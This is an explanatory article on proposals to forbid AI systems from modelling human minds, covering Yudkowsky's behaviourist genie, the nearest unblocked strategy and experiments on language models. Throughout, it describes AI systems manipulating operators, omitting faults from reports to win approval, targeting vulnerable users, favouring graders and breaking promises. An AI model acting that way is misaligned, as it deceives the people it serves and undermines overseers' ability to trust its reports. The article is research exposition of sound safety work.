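# How optimisers get round bans on modelling human minds

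## What does it mean to forbid an AI to model human minds?

A ban on modelling human minds is a proposed safety measure for advanced AI. The system could learn as much as its designers liked about materials, machines or software, but it could form only crude models of what people believe, want or feel. The hope is that a system that knows so little about its supervisors could not deceive or manipulate them. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Its main sources are theoretical essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote around 2015 and 2016 for Arbital, an online encyclopedia that has since closed.

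These writers worry about planners, systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences and comparing how well these serve a goal. A planner with the goal of moving freight cheaply would consider many schedules, predict the cost and delivery time of each, and carry out the one with the best prediction. It makes these predictions with a model, an internal structure that takes in a situation and a proposed action and outputs what would probably follow. People affect what follows, because an operator, meaning a person who instructs, supervises or can stop the system, may cancel a schedule halfway through. That decision reaches the planner through the operator channel, a physical path such as a keyboard or an approval button.

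The freight planner might predict its operator's decisions from a simple statistic about button presses, such as that approval arrives within an hour on nine days out of ten. Or it might work them out from what the operator has read, what they believe about the fleet and how much a late delivery would bother them. In the second case the planner has a mind-model: an internal structure, whatever it is called, that lets a system predict or steer a person's behaviour by tracking what the person believes, wants or feels. Seeking accuracy pushes a system towards mind-models. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* describes an AI that lives among people and looks for the most accurate explanation of what it observes. The AI ends up with models of why people do and say things, and also of why they want and think them.

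### How prediction turns into steering

Predicting a person sounds more innocent than manipulating one, but in a planner the same calculation does both. Suppose the planner must pick an action *a*, to which the operator will respond in some way *r*. It scores each action by

V(a) = Σᵣ P(r | a) · U(a, r)

where P(r | a) is the predicted probability of response *r* after action *a*, and U(a, r) measures how well the result serves the goal. It then takes the action with the highest score. If the response did not depend on the action, the planner could only adapt to it, as a walker adapts to a weather forecast. But operators react to what a system does and shows them, so P(r | a) changes with *a*, and an action can win the comparison merely because it makes a convenient response more likely. A progress report that leaves out a fault may outscore an honest one because approval follows it more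 often. The planner needs no separate faculty for manipulation to get this result.

Arbital's *User maximization* attributes the problem to how designers write the goal. Suppose a system must choose the policy with the highest probability of fulfilling its user's instructions. If the instructions are a variable inside that formula instead of a constant outside it, the designers have told the system to get easier instructions out of the user. Yudkowsky's more general claim in *User manipulation* is that any goal whose achievement passes through programmers or users gives the system a default incentive to optimise those people. A system can also steer people to make them easier to predict. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of recommender systems, which could increase engagement by making their users' behaviour more predictable.

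There is some experimental evidence that optimisation leads models to exploit people's weaknesses. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to make bookings with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure. It learned to report bookings that did not exist, or to talk users out of booking at all. In another, it learned to encourage harmful choices, such as taking up smoking, when that led to better ratings later in the conversation. Even when only 2% of users would reward such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and target them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

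The users in this experiment were language models, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such treatment. The trained model also wasn't strictly a planner, because the search for what worked happened over rounds of training rather than in deliberation before each reply. Still, the training signal was approval alone, and that was enough to reward the model for telling one sort of person from another.

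### The behaviourist genie

One response is to take away the knowledge that steering depends on. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than a permitted class of models allows. A model class is the set of models that a system is able or allowed to use for some subject. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviourist" alludes to the psychology of B. F. Skinner's day, when scientists thought it disreputable to discuss the mind's internal details.

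Yudkowsky used other names before settling on the current one. The revision history on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, starts with "Butlerian genie", after the commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against machines in the likeness of a human mind, and later has "mindblind genie". The limit also changed, from the amount of detail to the kind of model. Earlier drafts kept the AI from modelling minds beyond some point, or above an allowed cap, while the later text names a class of allowed models.

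The reason for the ban that bears most directly on control is to prevent the AI from manipulating its programmers. A genie without a detailed model of its programmers might still propose a bad plan, but it would struggle to work out which description of the plan would persuade them to approve it.

Yudkowsky also worried that the models themselves might be conscious and suffer. Arbital's *Mindcrime* starts from the observation that a more accurate model needs more detail. A rough model of an aeroplane needs only its shape, mass and engine power, but a model good enough for engineers must simulate the airflow over the wings, and begins to look like a simulation of the aeroplane in flight. Similarly, a very accurate model of a person named Fred might have to reproduce so much of human thinking that it would be a conscious being, though not necessarily Fred. A planner trying to predict Fred could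 run thousands or millions of hypotheses about him as models, some of them suffering, and delete each one when the evidence counted against it. Bostrom calls this kind of moral harm inside a computation "mindcrime".

Prediction may not require anything like this. Arbital acknowledges that an efficient model might manipulate probabilities over many possible people without running a particular one, and answers only that such a model could still contain enough person-like computation to matter. Nobody knows which computations are conscious. Yudkowsky sees this as a reason for the ban, because an AI that never models people in detail avoids the harm without anyone having to settle that question.

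By far the most speculative reason for the ban concerns distant superintelligences. According to Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an AI that wonders about life elsewhere might simulate a hostile superintelligence in enough detail for it to do damage from inside the simulation, or might give in to blackmail that it predicts such a being would attempt. Yudkowsky describes a subtler risk in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. Some designs tell the AI to care about whatever causes its sensory data, such as the programmers whose keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could run so many copies of that AI that the AI would conclude the superintelligence was the most likely cause of its keystrokes. One commenter on Arbital found this "really unconcerning", because speculation about aliens would matter only if it were a better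 way to develop powerful AI than whatever people on Earth were already doing. The reply was that a genie may hold far more computing power than its preferences let it use, so a smaller but unrestrained hostile mind inside it could be dangerous. The argument about operators does not depend on any of this.

Finally, Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would make self-improvement somewhat less accessible. An AI that redesigns itself has to reason about AI minds, including its own, and the ban could cover those too.

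Arbital outlines two ways of building such an AI. A cleanly designed genie, perhaps one able to modify itself, could detect when a problem was about to require modelling minds and route it to the permitted models. Alternatively, designers could use an AI that does not improve itself, runs on algorithms they know, and has been shaped to have little skill with people. They would then have to stop human models from forming in some other part of the system.

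Yudkowsky claimed only a limited benefit for either design. According to the Arbital article, building a behaviourist genie would still require solving most of the theory of safe task-performing AI and most of corrigibility, the problem of building a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The restriction might make those problems significantly easier, but the AI could not help with anything that requires understanding people. In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted even that benefit, arguing that an AI that is safe until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble some other way.

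### A check that does not depend on the system

Yudkowsky's reasons mostly concern what a system might do with a model of a human mind, or what might happen inside one. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, added a reason that concerns the people who inspect the system's work. Its scope is wider than the genie and includes any design for artificial general intelligence that learns what humans value, approve of or would do, which covers most of the leading proposals of the time.

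Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of engineers using an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers are fairly confident in the AI but not certain, so they first run it in isolation on invented city data. It produces sensible-looking designs, with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends on whether the AI has a model of human approval. If it has none, a design that looks good to the reviewers probably looks good because it is good. If it has one, the design may look good partly because the AI used its model of what reviewers like, so the review is weaker evidence that the design is good.

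To see how large the effect can be, suppose that one candidate design in ten is sound and that sound designs always pass review. If unsound designs pass by luck one time in twenty, about 69% of the designs that pass are sound. If the system instead shapes its designs to the reviewers' tastes, so that unsound ones pass four times in five, that share drops to about 12%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant express this in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more the output reflects the reviewers' judgement, the less independent a check that judgement can provide. They compare it to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers instead of the material, so that a higher score is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

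A version of the problem remains even when the system knows nothing about people. Engineers who repeatedly reject odd-looking designs and debug the system will select for systems whose faults they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, whereas a system with a human model can optimise for approval during every run. Their argument also depends on humans judging the system's work. Knowing a reviewer's tastes helps the system little when there is an independent test, such as a computer check of a mathematical proof.

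They also worried about ordinary programming errors. If a mistake reversed the sign of a system's objective, they would rather the objective concerned puzzles than human preferences. They thought modelling and manipulation were close together in the space of possible designs, so a small deviation from the intended system could turn one into the other. They also raised Bostrom's mindcrime and a small risk, in their view, that a system built to predict goal-directed people would develop goal-directed parts of its own. They did not consider the case decisive, and listed several difficulties of doing without human models. But they thought designers should make the choice early, because human models are worth having only if they are very good, and if they are a bad idea it is best to have none.

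### Exclusions, lists and the next-best option

In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky defines an epistemic exclusion as a restriction that stops an AI from modelling some part of reality, or makes it use a restricted class of models less accurate than the best it could achieve. Unlike most limits on AI, which govern what a system does, it limits what the system may know, and this is awkward because facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how one would build an AI that predicts everything else in the world very well but neither knows nor wants to know what is in your basement. Yudkowsky thinks a naive attempt would probably produce an AI with something that is not technically a model of the basement but serves the same function. Yudkowsky adds that a practical exclusion need not be perfect, only good enough for its purpose.

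A designer can ban certain models, such as those of the operator's beliefs, and permit all others (a blacklist), or permit certain models and ban all others (a whitelist). A whitelist might let the system predict people only with a table of their past responses. The behaviourist genie uses a whitelist for its models of minds. It still needs a way to identify which subjects involve minds, because the whitelist applies only to those.

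Yudkowsky's best-known objection to blacklists applies to actions as well as models. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. When its programmers give it more computing power, its options grow and it starts to plan how to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which the AI administers heroin, so it moves on to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances, and it considers researching a new drug that is not on the schedule. They forbid it to administer any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so. As each plan is blocked, it turns to paying humans to administer the drugs, then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Once the campaign is blocked too, the AI goes back to taking out the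 garbage and the problem seems solved. Later, when it has become too capable for anyone to edit it against its will, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

At each round the programmers add a penalty Pᵢ to the current measure of success, Uᵢ, to get a new one, Uᵢ₊₁. The penalty rules out the option they saw but leaves in place whatever made it score so well. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the reason: the banned behaviour was probably a high-value one by the system's own measure. Similar behaviours are then likely to score highly too, and the AI picks the best of those that escape the penalty. This is the nearest unblocked strategy, the option most like a forbidden one that the prohibition fails to cover. The AI bears its programmers no ill will, and it need not even represent the penalty as an obstacle. It simply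 has too many options for anyone to list every one that closely resembles a bad one.

An optimiser can search through models in the same way. In writing about mindcrime on Arbital, Yudkowsky warns that if designers block the most effective ways of modelling humans, the next best way is likely to be a strange loophole. A whitelist may not close it, since an approved "gravitational model" could secretly encode a human.

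Suppose the designers of a planner forbid it to model its operator's mind, and block every structure that represents the operator as a person with beliefs and wishes. The operator can type new instructions, or a stop command, at any time. Because a stop command ends the current plan, the planner cannot compare plans well without predicting when one will come. It is still allowed to model physical equipment, so it models "the process that produces keyboard input". A crude version of this model records how often and at what hours stop commands arrive, and is fairly harmless. A more accurate version needs hidden variables. One of them rises whenever the system's reports contain an unexplained cost, falls after a detailed explanation, and tends to be high shortly before a stop command. We would call this variable the operator's suspicion. Nothing in the model is labelled "suspicion" or "human",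 but the planner can still compare two drafts of a report by their effect on the variable and send the one that keeps it low.

One of Arbital's requirements for a behaviourist genie is a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is trying to model a human, including when it models something else that humans partly affect. That covers the keyboard, the approval button, the company's accounts and the traffic outside. The designers cannot forbid the planner to model all of those and still expect it to plan.

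## Why would a planner be pushed to model people at all?

The planner in the keyboard example ends up tracking something like suspicion because it plans worse otherwise. Modelling people can help a planner because people cause much of what it has to predict, operators can approve or stop its plans, and people often judge a system's work during training. These pressures can act separately, so removing one may leave the others in place.

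### Accuracy, goals and supervision

A delivery time depends on traffic and engine faults, but also on whether a dispatcher reroutes a lorry, a driver takes a long break or an operator cancels the run. Write Y for the delivery time, X for everything the freight planner knows about the physical situation, and H for what is going on in the minds of the people involved. The uncertainty that remains once the planner has used X splits into two parts:

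Var(Y | X) = E[Var(Y | X, H) | X] + Var(E[Y | X, H] | X)

The second part is the error that the planner could remove by knowing H. It is zero if people make no difference to the expected delivery time, or if X already determines what they will do. Otherwise the planner gains accuracy by modelling people, and this part becomes a larger share of the total error as the planner's other models improve. Suppose physical causes contribute 12 units of error and people contribute 4, a quarter of the total. If engineers improve the traffic and engine models until physical causes contribute 1 unit, the same 4 units from people become four fifths of the total.

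The pressure to model people exists even in tasks that seem unrelated to them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transit system exists to serve its passengers, and that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

Having a goal gives a planner a further reason to model people, especially the operator whose approval it needs. Suppose the freight planner can propose a fast schedule, worth 100 points if the operator approves it and nothing otherwise, or a cautious one that always passes and is worth 60. The operator is lenient on half of all days, approving the fast schedule 90% of the time, and strict on the other half, approving it 10% of the time. If the planner has only the average approval rate to go on, the fast schedule has an expected score of 50, so it always picks the cautious one and scores 60. If it can tell which sort of day it is, it can propose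 the fast schedule on lenient days and the cautious one on strict days, averaging 75 points. If it can also make the operator lenient every day, perhaps by choosing what to report first, its average rises to 90. Predicting the operator therefore adds 15 points to the planner's average score, and influencing them adds another 15.

A planner can have a strong incentive to model its operator even when the operator contributes little to its overall prediction error. An operator who steps in once a year hardly affects the average delivery time, but the planner may lose a great deal on that one occasion. Not every goal creates this incentive, and designers can use causal diagrams to check whether a particular goal does.

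Training a system on human judgements can push it to model the people judging. Engineers who reward a system purely for results need not teach it much about themselves. If the task is to design a stronger alloy, a testing machine can supply a score that depends on the metal. But a system can reach good results through reasoning its designers would object to, so some safety proposals have people assess its reasoning too. Their assessments depend on what they find clear or suspicious and how long an argument they can follow. Training on these assessments gives the system more information about humans than training on test results does, and the system can score better by using it.

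How much information about people feedback on reasoning adds depends on the task. It adds a lot to alloy design, which had very little before. It adds proportionally little to a marketing task, where the results already depend on what people want. One could therefore argue that the choice of task matters more than the choice of training method, and that developers should steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales.

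Inspecting a system's reasoning is also a way to catch it planning to manipulate someone, so designers who give up inspection to keep the system ignorant of its overseers lose a safeguard. Whether they should give it up depends largely on how good they expect oversight to be. Some extra modelling of humans is reasonable to accept if overseers can usually tell honest reasoning from manipulative reasoning, but if they usually can't, inspection teaches the system about them and provides little protection.

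### What competence requires

The argument so far shows only that a model of people would be useful. Two theorems by Google DeepMind researchers address the stronger claim that a sufficiently capable system must contain a model of its environment.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied an agent that makes one decision in an environment of connected variables. They represented the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables, decides, and receives a utility. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. The environment then changes through local interventions, which each reset or shift one variable without reference to the others. The agent knows what has changed but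 has to do well without retraining.

The theorem's two main assumptions are that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, and that the agent's decision does not influence the environmental variables that determine its utility. In almost all such problems, if an agent decides optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the full causal network among the variables that affect its utility, including those it cannot see. If its regret is small but not zero, its policies determine an approximate network. The errors in this network grow roughly in proportion to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing.

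A system's behaviour can reveal its causal model. Suppose a system must predict whether its operator will stop a plan. An experimenter makes the operator worried with probability *q*, and otherwise forces an approval. If a worried operator stops the plan with probability *p*, the overall probability of a stop is *qp*, so the best forecast changes from "approve" to "stop" when *qp* passes one half. If an optimal forecaster switches at *q* = 5/9, then *p* must be 0.9. The proof uses switching points like this to recover the whole network.

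So a system that still forecast well after any change in the operator's mood, reading or beliefs would have to encode how those things lead to a stop command, which would be a model of the operator's mind or close to one. But the theorem assumes robustness to interventions on every variable, and nobody requires that of a freight planner. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to learn some causal knowledge, though less than the full network. The theorem also doesn't cover steering, because it assumes the system's decision cannot influence the operator. They expect it to extend to such cases, since that assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

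In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) let the agent change its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, the agent sees each state in full, and it can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. Each goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as visiting one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

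Now suppose that, on every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Someone who can only watch its choices can then work out an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event happens half the time and δ is 10%, the estimate is within about 0.11 of the true probability when the agent can handle goals of depth 50, and within about 0.03 at depth 500.

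The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible outcomes, such as at most *k* of its next 50 reports winning approval or more than *k* winning it. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. If it starts to prefer "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 35, its policy reflects an approval rate of about 70%. Richens and colleagues tried a version of this procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with low average error as long as average performance on long goals was good.

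If the operator is part of the environment, these probabilities include the chance that a given report wins approval in a given situation, which is the P(r | a) that a planner uses to score its actions. A planner that is good at long tasks that involve its operator therefore contains the information needed to pick the report most likely to win approval. Leaving an explicit world model out of the design does not prevent this, because the theorem holds for any architecture.

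The world model in Richens and colleagues' theorem need not include a model of minds, though. In a fully observed environment, a table of approval rates for each report in each visible situation would satisfy the theorem without representing anyone's beliefs or moods. The theorem also assumes that the environment's dynamics stay fixed and that the agent can get from any state to any other. These assumptions fit human operators badly, because people's responses change as they learn and a permanent shutdown cannot be undone. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

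They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. It may still have to know which of two reports wins approval more often, but that ranking doesn't determine the probability of approval for either report.

A planner cannot directly observe an operator's worry, so results about partly hidden environments matter more here. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such environments and to agents that act partly at random. The extension relies on goals that refer to the hidden states. It could apply to an agent that can reliably bring about various sequences of states such as "the operator is satisfied", but not to one whose goals refer only to the approval light. Cifuentes notes that when goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need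 not know the underlying world.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a result about memory that works with observations alone. The agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions, and it has to do well only on average. Suppose two histories end with the same idle approval button. In one, the operator has just found an unexplained cost and will stop the plan with probability 0.9. In the other, the operator has read a full explanation and will stop it with probability 0.1. An agent whose memory treats these histories alike has to bet the same way in both, so it wins half the time on average, while an agent that tells them apart wins nine times in ten. To do well on such bets, an agent therefore needs a memory that separates the two histories.

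This result comes closer than the others to proving that a planner needs something like the "suspicion" variable. The planner's memory has to keep a distinction that serves the same predictive purpose as suspicion, but it can store that distinction in any form. Nayebi shows that if two agents both meet the standard and remember nothing unnecessary, their memories are the same except for a reversible relabelling. Helpfully for designers, the result applies only to distinctions that the agent's tasks test, so a planner can ignore the operator's suspicion if none of its tasks depends on it.

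### User models inside language models

Experiments on language models can show whether real systems contain models of people, but finding such a model doesn't reveal why it is there. To test whether a system was pushed to model people, researchers need a comparison, such as the same system before and after training that rewards knowledge of people.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found a model of the user inside the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. They used language models to generate 13,900 conversations in which the imaginary user had an assigned age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these attributes from the chatbot's internal activity. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age,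 97% for socioeconomic status, 96% for education and 94% for gender.

To get those figures, the researchers added an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot was about to name the attribute, which may have prompted it to work out the answer. Probes trained without that cue, on activity at the end of the user's own message, still reached 91% to 96%.

The user model also affected what the chatbot wrote. Chen and colleagues pushed the chatbot's internal activity towards one attribute or its opposite, then asked GPT-4 to match the resulting answers to the attributes. With the better set of probes, GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the 30 questions per attribute. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but it said there were no direct flights after the researchers set socioeconomic status to low in its user model.

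This second step matters because a probe can detect information that has little influence on behaviour. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions, steering along the direction that best separated the cases raised the outcome score only from 0.132 to 0.156, and introduced refusals and repetition. Steering along another direction raised it to 0.530.

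Newer language models also model their users. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) examines 13 user attributes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. A compressed "user vector" extracted from each model kept nearly all the information about these attributes that probes could find in the model's full internal state.

None of this shows what produced the user models. A plausible cause is pretraining, which rewards a model for accurately predicting text that people wrote, because a writer's age or schooling helps predict the next word. A model of someone's age and schooling also falls short of a full model of their mind. To steer an operator, a planner would benefit from modelling what the operator believes about the current plan and what would change their mind.

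### Training that rewards knowing the judge

Williams and colleagues compared models' behaviour before and after training them on simulated users' ratings. The model had already been safety-trained and at first behaved almost entirely properly, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model could reach the highest possible score only by singling out the susceptible users, and it did so even when their descriptions did not call them gullible. Harmful behaviour also rose when the researchers repeated the training on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

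This is good evidence that approval-based training creates pressure to use information about people, but weaker evidence that the training creates the user model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had probably already learned to tell a dependent character from an independent one from its pretraining text, and the experiment did not test for an internal user model before or after training. Most likely, training led the system to use an existing ability for a new purpose. If so, designers who want a ban have to worry about knowledge that a system acquired before anyone rewarded it for manipulation.

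The pressure also persisted despite attempts to counteract it. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In another attempt, a second language model screened out harmful conversations before training. Instead of lying about bookings to avoid bad ratings, the booking assistant then learned to discourage users from booking, which was harder to detect.

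Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge it and can learn only what works on raters in general. That can still be enough to exploit raters. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions.

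More recent evidence concerns what a system learns about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Observing good behaviour isn't enough to determine this, because a model whose goal is to help its user and a model whose goal is a high score will act identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

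The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents from which it would learn, for instance, that the grader prefers one way of writing loops in code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy writes code in a given style, the measurement is

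R(grader wants the style, users don't) − R(users want the style, grader doesn't)

A positive result means that the model does what the grader wants when another party wants something different. Their wishes must conflict because, in early trials, the researchers taught models only what one party wanted, and the models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same.

To test the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement identified the right party in nearly every test, but on three of the four evaluations it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the measurement, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

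They then applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more often late in training than early. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, its behaviour changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results on the other two were mixed.

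The effect extended to honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the preferences were reversed, it broke its promise 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time in the same two conditions. The gap between conditions also grew from the early version to the late one in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

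Højmark and colleagues also measured models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style of code, the ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86. The corresponding shifts for Kimi K2.5 were 2 and 15 points.

These comparisons are of the right kind, and they point to pressure from supervision. They don't show that the models built a model of a mind, because the grader in the documents was an automated program. But the explanation that Højmark and colleagues favour would apply equally to a human judge. Working out what the judge will reward earns high scores in almost any task, so training on many tasks tends to reinforce it. Training doesn't easily correct this strategy either, since a model that successfully anticipates the grader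 gives it nothing to penalise.

The most complete evidence comes from reports by Anthropic that Højmark and colleagues summarise. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders became more common as training went on. When researchers steered the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Steering can disrupt other things too, so the missing information may not explain the whole fall. But if it explains any of it, the representation was raising the model's reward, and a designer who removed it and continued the same training would reward the model for learning it again.

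## How can a forbidden model come back under another description?

A ban on mind-models takes some models away from a planner, but the planner still gains just as much from predicting people accurately. What happens next follows from how a search responds to a penalty. Let L(M) be the prediction error of a model M, and suppose the planner, or the training process that shapes it, looks for the model with the lowest error. The designers draw up a set B of forbidden models and add a penalty λ to the score of each, so the search now minimises

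L(M) + λ · [M is in B]

where the bracket is 1 for a forbidden model and 0 for any other. When λ is large, the search abandons everything in B and settles on the best model outside it.

Suppose the best forbidden model of an operator has an error of 4, and a crude table of past button presses has an error of 10. The designers may expect the ban to raise the planner's error by 6, and accept this. But if a model outside the banned set B tracks much the same facts under another description, with an error of 4.1, the search will select it, and the ban will raise the error by only 0.1. Raising the penalty λ makes no difference, because it doesn't apply to models outside B. The substitute's error is 5.9 lower than the table's, and that difference is the optimisation pressure to find a way round the ban.

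### When to expect a substitute

Arbital's article on the nearest unblocked strategy lists three preconditions for the problem. Its examples are about actions, but the same conditions apply to models.

A forbidden model can come back under another description only if the system is running a search that, when one option is blocked, can find a similar one that meets the same criterion. Any system that learns by reducing its prediction error runs such a search, even if it never plans, because training rewards whatever predicts well. A program with one fixed, hand-written model of its operator does not.

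In the comments under the article, Christiano largely accepted the argument but took it as a reason to reject AI designs that maximise something and are then patched with ad hoc penalties. Christiano thought this approach looked doomed, so a design with this problem would probably be unworkable for other reasons too. Yudkowsky replied that even the designs Christiano preferred would probably end up maximising something over a large space of options. A ban on mind-models has much the same form as the designs Christiano criticised, since the system must predict as well as it can without modelling minds.

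The options must also be too many and too irregular for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours. In an ideal game of tic-tac-toe, designers who forbid the centre square can check that none of the other eight does the same job. Physical games allow many more actions. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some for chess, such as bribing the opponent with candy or switching pieces while the opponent looks away. A related entry, *Rich domain*, ranks the human brain as richer than real-world tic-tac-toe but less rich than the Internet.

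Models are just as hard to list. A record of forty decisions, each an approval or a rejection, can take 2⁴⁰ forms, about 1.1 trillion. A yes-or-no variable such as "the operator is suspicious" amounts to a rule that sorts these possible records into two groups. *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* points out that for any forty yes-or-no attributes, there are 2 to the power of 2⁴⁰ such rules. Most of them are useless for prediction. But if the designers ban only one exact useful rule, the planner can still use any of the more than a trillion others that differ from it on a single record, and nearly all of those would work about as well.

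Finally, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. People can't identify every good move in chess, but a chess program has an exact definition of a won position, so nobody has to keep patching how it plays. Arbital contrasts this with a very early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

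Mind-modelling fits this last condition less neatly. Yudkowsky argues that human values are complicated, and that a simple word like "poisonous" covers a very irregular set of molecules. "Model of a person" may cover an equally irregular set of computations. But the ban concerns one property rather than everything people care about, so a short definition may be possible, such as "whatever lets a system steer a person by tracking what the person thinks". Recognising a mind-model is a separate problem, and may be harder than defining one.

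### Recovering a fact from its neighbours

Yudkowsky's basement example shows how a blocked fact can return under another description. Suppose the basement holds a row of computers, and the AI has to predict the household's electricity bill, the warmth of the floor above and the hum that visitors hear on the stairs. To predict all three accurately, it needs a quantity that accounts for them together, perhaps "unexplained load on the ground-floor circuit". This quantity rises when someone adds a computer and falls when someone removes one. The AI has no model labelled "basement", but it can use this quantity to make most of the predictions that such a model would allow.

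Alongside the basement, Yudkowsky gives the example of a very good mathematician who must never know or care whether 333 is prime. The mathematician knows the rule of casting out nines, by which a number is divisible by nine if its digits add up to a multiple of nine. The digits of 333 add up to nine, so the designers have to block the rule for that number. If somebody then asks for 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), the mathematician gets 333 and learns two of its factors. The designers could block that calculation too, but 9 × 37 also equals 333. Each new block makes the mathematician worse at ordinary arithmetic, and the arithmetic that remains still implies that 333 is not prime.

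An operator's state of mind is more like the basement than like 333. Key presses, accounts and schedules provide a great deal of evidence about what the operator thinks, even though they don't logically settle it, and more evidence arrives every day.

A planner might make nearly the same predictions without recovering the forbidden belief. *JFK was not assassinated: prior probability zero events*, a LessWrong post that Arbital links to as the "epistemic version" of the nearest unblocked strategy, describes an agent that assigns zero probability to President Kennedy's assassination, so no evidence can change its mind. At first it treats the films as fakes and the body as a double's. But every attempt to expose the conspiracy fails, so the agent comes to expect that new evidence will also point to an assassination. If it investigates thoroughly enough, it may settle on a single undetectable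 miracle, in which Lee Harvey Oswald missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment for unrelated reasons. By then its forecasts are almost the same as those of an agent that believes the standard story.

If designers made a planner unable to believe that its operator is ever suspicious, it could still come to model that suspicion under another description. It would have to explain runs of rejections, and might attribute them to an intermittent keyboard fault that unexplained costs trigger. The ban would make its forecasts worse mainly before it found that substitute.

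### An operator reduced to one number

In a small example of the whole process, an operator is always either trusting or suspicious. Between one decision and the next, the operator switches state with probability 0.1. A trusting operator presses "approve" with probability 0.9 and a suspicious one with probability 0.2. Otherwise the operator presses "reject". The planner sees which key the operator presses, but not the operator's state.

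An unrestricted planner would keep track of *b*, the probability that the operator is trusting. The probability *x* that the next key is "approve" is then

x = 0.9b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.2 + 0.7b

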